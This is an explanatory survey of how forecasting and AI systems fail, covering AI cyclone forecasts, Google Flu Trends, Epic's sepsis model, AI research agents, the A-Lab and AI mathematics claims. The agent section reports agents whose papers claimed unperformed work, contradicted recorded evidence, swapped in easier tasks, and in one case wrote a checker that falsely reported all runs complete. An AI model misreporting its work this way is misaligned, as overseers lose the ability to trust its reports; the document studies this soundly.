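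FGN and GenCast both underestimated the peak winds of cyclones in 2025, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10 per cent. The AI ensembles also had too little spread around the cyclones, so the true wind speed fell outside their forecast range too often. The physics-based ensemble was not well calibrated either, because its spread was too wide at short and intermediate lead times.

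Both findings can hold because the broad winds that largely determine a cyclone's path are common in the training data, while its strongest winds are rare and occupy a small area near the centre. ERA5 also makes cyclones too weak, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would still underestimate their strength. Developers had fine-tuned FGN and GenCast on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger winds, but the models' wind speeds remained closer to those in ERA5. The original training data may still have influenced the models, although the study didn't test the cause.

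A forecast can also put the strong winds in the right place while making them too weak. If every wind speed in a forecast is 20 per cent too low, the area with the strongest tenth of its winds is still the same. Chalumeau and colleagues compared such areas, using each model's own distribution of wind speeds, and FGN again did best. FGN and GenCast also predicted lower pressures in storms with stronger winds, much as in the reference data. In their forecasts for 2025, larger errors in position were only moderately associated with larger errors in strength. An authority planning an evacuation could therefore get a good forecast of where a storm will land and still prepare for a weaker storm than the one that arrives.

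The 90 per cent figure covers only storms that at least ten forecasts from every model had detected at five or more lead times, which excluded 12 of the 53 storms from 2025. The researchers also started with cyclones known to have occurred, so the study can't measure how often the models predict storms that never form. An advantage on typical paths may not extend to rare ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons (2025)* reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone paths overall but did worse on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

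An AI model can help estimate how often rare events occur even when its own estimates are wrong. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, studied heat waves in a simplified physics-based climate model, where they could establish the true frequencies by running 50,000 simulations. An AI model trained on 100 simulated years got the frequencies wrong, even for heat waves that should occur about once a decade. The researchers then used its short forecasts to guide 400 simulations, with the physics-based model still simulating the heat waves themselves. At regular intervals, they duplicated the simulations that seemed to be heading for a heat wave and stopped less promising ones, keeping track of how this changed the probabilities. This gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years.

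### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used people's searches to estimate the current share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports this share, but its figures arrive one to two weeks late.

Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They took 50 million common search queries and measured how well each one, on its own, tracked the CDC's figures in nine US regions. They then combined the best-scoring queries and found that the top 45 gave the most accurate estimates on held-back data. The model had the form

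logit(share of visits) = a + b × logit(share of searches)

where logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), and a and b are constants fitted to past data. On later weeks that had played no part in the fitting, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

The formula assumes that the relationship between illness and searching stays the same. If b is close to 1 and healthy people's worries double the number of flu searches, the estimate roughly doubles too, even if no more people are ill. The choice of queries added another risk, because irrelevant queries could rise and fall with the flu by coincidence. If only one in a million of the 50 million candidates did so, there would be 50 of them. Searches for high-school basketball were among the 100 best matches because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. The engineers left them out, but they could not be sure of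 recognising every coincidence.

The first large error came in 2009, when a new strain of flu spread in spring and summer and Google's flu estimates were too low. Google revised the model that autumn, but David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They were more than 50 per cent too high in the 2011–12 season, and during the next season *Nature* reported an estimate more than double the CDC's figure.

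Lazer and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, predicting the current level from two-week-old CDC figures. Google's average error was 56 per cent larger than this method's. Combining Google's estimates with the CDC figures reduced Google's error by more than half, so the searches did contain useful information. An overestimate one week made another more likely the next, a pattern Google could have used to correct its errors.

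"The Parable of Google Flu" suggested that changes to the search engine were partly responsible for Google Flu Trends' overestimates. Google had started suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough, which could increase flu searches without any rise in flu cases. Google's engineers blamed heavy news coverage. Google could check every estimate against the CDC's figures within two weeks, but it revised the model only occasionally. Outside researchers couldn't examine the choice of queries because Google never published the full list.

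Google added CDC data to its Google Flu Trends model in 2014 and stopped publishing estimates in 2015. That year Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou published ARGO, a method that combines search data with recent CDC figures and refits its model every week. It was more accurate than Google Flu Trends on past data. ARGO still assumes that searches and illness are related, but when that relationship changes, the new CDC figures correct its estimates.

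### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, developed a model that uses a patient's record to estimate the risk of sepsis during a hospital stay, before anyone has diagnosed it. Epic fitted the model to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. They were relying on the patterns at those three health systems to hold for their own patients.

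Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) independently measured an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

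At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 per cent of those it flagged had the condition, so clinicians would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. In 183 cases, the model flagged a patient with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics. An alert could help these patients most, but they made up only 7 per cent of the sepsis cases. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it.

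The two sets of AUC figures differ partly because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic's definition relied on billing codes and on when clinicians acted, so the model could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested the effect of timing on about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 when they included scores from the whole stay, and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they used only scores from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection.

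Patients' records eventually show who had sepsis, so any hospital using Epic's sepsis model could have compared its alerts with the outcomes. But such a study takes staff, data and an agreed definition of sepsis, and nobody required hospitals to publish their findings. Researchers outside Epic also had limited information about how the proprietary model worked. Michigan's results appeared six years after the training data ended.

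In 2022 Epic announced a revised sepsis model. The company changed the definition of sepsis onset, reduced the model's reliance on doctors' orders for antibiotics and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures are for the original version, so they don't measure the revised model's accuracy. Local training addresses the assumption that failed at Michigan, but hospitals may then have differently fitted models, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about another. A useful test of the revised version would again need to separate scores produced before doctors suspected sepsis from those produced afterwards.

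### Confounded causes and unreported successes

Records of systems in use seldom show why a system failed, because several things change at once. News coverage, changes to the search engine and badly chosen queries could all have raised Google's flu estimates in the same winters, and nobody can rerun those winters with only one of these causes present. Michigan's patients, dates and definition of sepsis all differed from those at Epic's original hospitals. In weather forecasting, the physics-based models also change. ECMWF halved the grid spacing of its ensemble in June 2023, partway through the earlier of the two periods that Chalumeau and colleagues studied. They note that they can't attribute the difference between the periods to the AI models' fine-tuning alone. Sun and colleagues could identify a cause because they retrained the same network with only the strong storms removed.

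A medical system can also change the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis, researchers may later count a useful alert as a false alarm. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the alerts help patients. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested that by randomly assigning 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to care with or without alerts from Epic's original model. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. The model had poor accuracy elsewhere, but it led to faster treatment in this trial, where pharmacists as well as doctors received the alerts.

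Published cases are also a poor guide to how often systems fail, because a surprising failure is more likely to attract a study or a news story than years of adequate service. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems fail, and researchers write about 40 per cent of the failures but only 2 per cent of the successes. They would describe 20 failures and 19 successes, so about half the published cases would be failures, compared with 5 per cent of all the systems. Failures can also be underreported, since companies publicise successes and may keep failures private. Weather archives are less prone to both biases because they keep routine forecasts whether or not they were right. Few hospitals or companies publish a comparable record of their systems' predictions and what happened afterwards.

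## Studies of AI systems that carry out research

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model outputs code or a request for a measurement, the program returns the result, and the model uses it to choose the next step. Agents can therefore carry out the whole generate-and-check loop, including the search for new facts, which ordinary training leaves out. They also leave a written record of each step, so researchers can see what an agent did when a result contradicted its hypothesis.

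### Reading the working records

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific fields. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to discover something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a solution, by adding reagents to a limited sample and watching for colours and solids. They tested three models, all now superseded (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each with two versions of the surrounding software, or scaffold. The best combinations of model and scaffold had nearly perfect scores on the more guided simulation tasks, but none reached 60 per cent on the hardest version of the ion task.

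To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in 626 records as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and mark how they connected. In 68 per cent of the records, the agent collected evidence that it never used. In 53 per cent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. The agent changed a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26 per cent of the records, and ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7 per cent.

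The 68 per cent is the share of records with any unused evidence, so it partly depends on how much evidence each agent collected. If an agent overlooks one result in ten, 41 per cent of records with five results will contain an overlooked one, as will 88 per cent of records with 20. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and used its tools most, had the highest rate of unused evidence (81 per cent). The 26 per cent is also hard to interpret, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. A contradiction that leads to neither a revision nor an alternative hypothesis is a clearer sign of trouble, and occurred in 8 to 24 per cent of records, depending on the model.

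Three experts reviewed the labels in 25 of the records and agreed with the model's choices 95.7 per cent of the time. But they were judging labels the model had already supplied, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have chosen the same labels on their own.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds can't repair these habits. In their statistical analysis of task success, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent. But the comparison probably favoured the model as the explanation, because the models differed widely in ability while the two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model wrote down its actions. A second experiment supports their conclusion better. They started some agents with the opening steps of an earlier successful attempt. One or two steps were enough to improve results on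 routine tasks, but on tasks such as identifying ions, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution.

### Follow-up papers on open problems

The researchers knew the answers to those tasks. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 15 unsolved problems. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions that a successful follow-up would have to meet. One problem is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. Nine agents each wrote a paper on each problem, with access to the original paper, its code and data, and the internet, and with no time limit.

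None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the text claimed work that the agent hadn't done.

The score of zero partly reflects a strict standard, because a paper failed if it missed a single condition. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments began, and 83 missed the scientific targets. Newer models did much better than older ones on integrity. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents failed it every time. If papers had needed to meet only 90 per cent of the conditions for scientific success, four of Astra's would have passed that part.

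GPT-6 Astra also graded all the papers, including its own. Since models tend to accept their own mistakes, this could have raised Astra's own grades, but it can't explain why every paper failed. The scientists read some of the papers without knowing which agent had written each one. All 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal agreed with the automatic grading. Agreement was 83 per cent for other weaknesses that the grading covered. The papers they read came from three other models, so the comparison doesn't show how fairly Astra graded itself.

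The researchers then read the working records of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent was lenient in checking its own work. In 34, it recorded that it had missed a requirement instead of trying to fix it, and in 21 it replaced the required work with something easier. Lee and colleagues describe the 64 as a random sample of 105 submissions, the number seven agents would have produced, so the sample may underrepresent the newest models.

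In one record, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, using the list of experiments from the first. Because that list left out four planned runs, the checker reported that 41 out of 41 runs were complete, although those four had never started.

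Lee and colleagues compared papers by the same agent and found almost no relationship between how long the agent ran and the share of conditions met.

### Agents given the questions of unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, relied on expert judgement instead of a list of conditions. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors review its answer as they would a conference submission. The two questions were about the personas that language models adopt and how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model such as TabPFN has been given. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments.

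The agent did all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. But the authors gave the two papers scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

The agent's first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but it abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. On the first question, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the second, it tried a few signals from inside the network, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The alarm that Nguyen and colleagues later published, which works by retraining part of the network, appears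 to be their own answer to the question.

Dropping a hypothesis too early and ignoring contrary evidence are opposite errors, but both come from misjudging how much a result shows. Suppose an idea has a 50 per cent chance of being right. A small experiment would detect the effect 30 per cent of the time if it exists, and would falsely report one 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A negative result lowers the probability only to 42 per cent, so giving up at that point would be premature. The study's design may have contributed to the problem, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not abstain.

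A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts. It never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agent usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing its claims rather than starting again. This suggests that the model was better at judging research than at producing it. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good.

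Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to support a stronger conclusion. Yet the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in the study by Lee and colleagues. That check used a different standard, counting any mismatch between a paper and its code, whatever the reason. The instructions may also have helped, because Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its helper agents, and it caught five false reports before they reached a final paper.

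Repeating the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software led to similar problems, although this agent found a suitable real dataset. The evidence still covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they have released the expert reviews so that others can judge.

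### Making agents record what they believe

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, propose a Hypothesis Evolution Protocol that makes an agent keep a permanent register of its hypotheses. It works as follows:

1. The agent enters a hypothesis, a prediction that would test it, and the probability that it is true, say 35 per cent.
2. It runs a test and attaches the result to the hypothesis.
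3. It certifies whether a computed result is trustworthy. If it doesn't, the software stores the result but leaves the probability unchanged.
4. It states a new probability and gives its reasons.
5. It can declare the hypothesis supported at 80 per cent or above, or refuted at 20 per cent or below. It can also shelve a hypothesis that it can't test further.

The agent can also refine a hypothesis or merge several into one, but only if the earlier ones already have evidence or a verdict.

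Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol by having an agent find which crystal structure a fixed simulation model favoured for each compound in a family, and explain the pattern. In three runs without the protocol, an agent using GPT-5.5 spent 83 per cent of its classified steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. With the protocol, an update directly followed new evidence 78 per cent of the time.

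Much of this difference comes from how belief updates were counted. Any change to a probability in the register automatically counted as one, and the comparison agent had no register. The experiment shows that a capable model will keep and use a register, but not that the register makes conclusions more accurate. The model does have to be capable. In one run, the older GPT-4.1 entered three hypotheses and never attached evidence to any of them.

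The register recorded some real reversals. For example, the probability of one plausible explanation of the crystal patterns fell from 50 to 14 per cent. But every hypothesis that started above 70 per cent ended up as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that either the agent gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it didn't test those hypotheses severely enough to overturn them. The register isn't enough to tell which is right, because the same agent chose the tests, certified the results and set the probabilities.

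A severe test is one that a false hypothesis would probably fail. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 80 per cent and would certainly pass a test if it were true. Passing should raise its probability only to 82 per cent if it would also pass 90 per cent of the time when false, but to 98 per cent if it would pass just 10 per cent of the time when false. An agent that chose only easy tests could fill its register with successes that were weak evidence, much like a player in the 2-4-6 task who makes only positive tests. Merged hypotheses needed the least new evidence because they started at an average of 81 per cent, already above the threshold for support.

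In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured whether a similar record improves accuracy. Their scaffold, EpiCompass, tracks hypotheses, evidence and beliefs. It also has the model choose among four candidates whenever it proposes a hypothesis, and review the whole record before submitting an answer. They tested it on NewtonBench, where agents run simulated experiments to discover altered laws of physics. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, EpiCompass raised the share of laws the agent recovered from 46.6 to 60.9 per cent. Cases in which the agent recognised contrary evidence but kept its hypothesis fell from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent of 243 runs.

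Recording beliefs accounted for only part of the gain. Removing the belief updates lowered performance by 3.2 percentage points on NewtonBench and 11.1 on a set of chemistry problems. The overall improvement still counts against the claim that scaffolds hardly matter, which was based on a comparison of two simple scaffolds.

### A robot laboratory and its new materials

In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 targets. The targets came from computer calculations of which compounds should be stable. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and examined the products with X-rays. A program compared each X-ray pattern with the one expected from the target. If too little of the target had formed, the software could propose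 another recipe.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their main objection was that each element had its own positions in the predicted compounds, whereas many real materials are disordered, with two similar metals sharing the same positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can produce X-ray patterns that differ only in a few weak peaks. Leeman and colleagues judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. They also found that automated analysis of such patterns was not yet reliable.

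The A-Lab took real measurements, but many of them, like the numbers 2, 4, 8, fitted more than one hypothesis. Its predictions left out disorder, so the right answer was often missing from its hypothesis space, and a good match with the expected pattern couldn't reveal this. Chemists who knew that certain metals often share positions in a crystal could see that a disordered structure was possible. The A-Lab team replied that it had wanted to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the samples better. The dispute was about which compounds the robots had made. Their ability to make and measure compounds for 17 days was an achievement in itself.

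### Old solutions and new proofs in mathematics

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems and made progress on 11 others. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, the model had found ten existing papers and no new proofs, and Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

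No search can fully confirm that a problem is unsolved, but the mistake here was in the announcement. GPT-5 had done something useful, because mathematicians may describe the same problem in different terms, and a solution in an old paper is easy to miss.

By 2026 the claims had become much stronger. On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that, according to Quartz (2026), had each been open for at least ten years. It published a 249-page manuscript with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proofs contained no uses of "sorry", the keyword that lets a Lean user skip a step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists Erdős problems 146 and 180 among those solved. It explains that the model generated the mathematical arguments, while OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean.

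A proof that passes Lean's checks is far better evidence than the A-Lab's X-ray patterns or the 2025 announcement, because the theorem follows from the stated assumptions even if the model that found it is unreliable. But someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction on whole numbers from zero upwards gives 2 − 5 = 0, so a formula copied straight from a paper can change meaning. They also have to check that nobody added a convenient assumption. Lean doesn't check whether a proof is new, so it wouldn't have prevented the mistake of 2025.

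If a proof has not been formalised, mathematicians have to check it by reading the argument. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of the First Proof challenge, which experts had drawn from their own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. An expert must follow every step of a manuscript that has no Lean proof. If that took two weeks per manuscript, a hundred manuscripts would take one person almost four years. A model can now produce mathematics faster than people can check it, unless a computer can check the proofs.

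### What the cases can't show about rates

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often a system succeeds. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems its model had tried without success before the August announcement. Ten solutions would be a success rate of 83 per cent if the model had tried 12 problems, but 1 per cent if it had tried 1,000. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have announced advances in mathematics, and the same question applies to those and to the 722 manuscripts.

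The A-Lab had the reverse problem. It reported how many targets it attempted, and its 41 successes out of 58 give a rate of 71 per cent. But if Leeman and colleagues are right, the rate for new materials was zero. A useful rate needs both a full count of attempts and a reliable check of each result. Formal proofs make this possible in mathematics. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues describe their work in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* as the first large-scale evaluation of how well models can solve open problems by writing such proofs.

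The controlled studies count their failures, but their samples are small. Both attempts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed, which would happen a quarter of the time even if half of all such attempts succeeded. Each agent in the study by Lee and colleagues failed all 15 times. If the problems were a random sample of such work, this result would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 18 per cent. But the scientists chose the problems themselves, so even that limit may not apply to other research.
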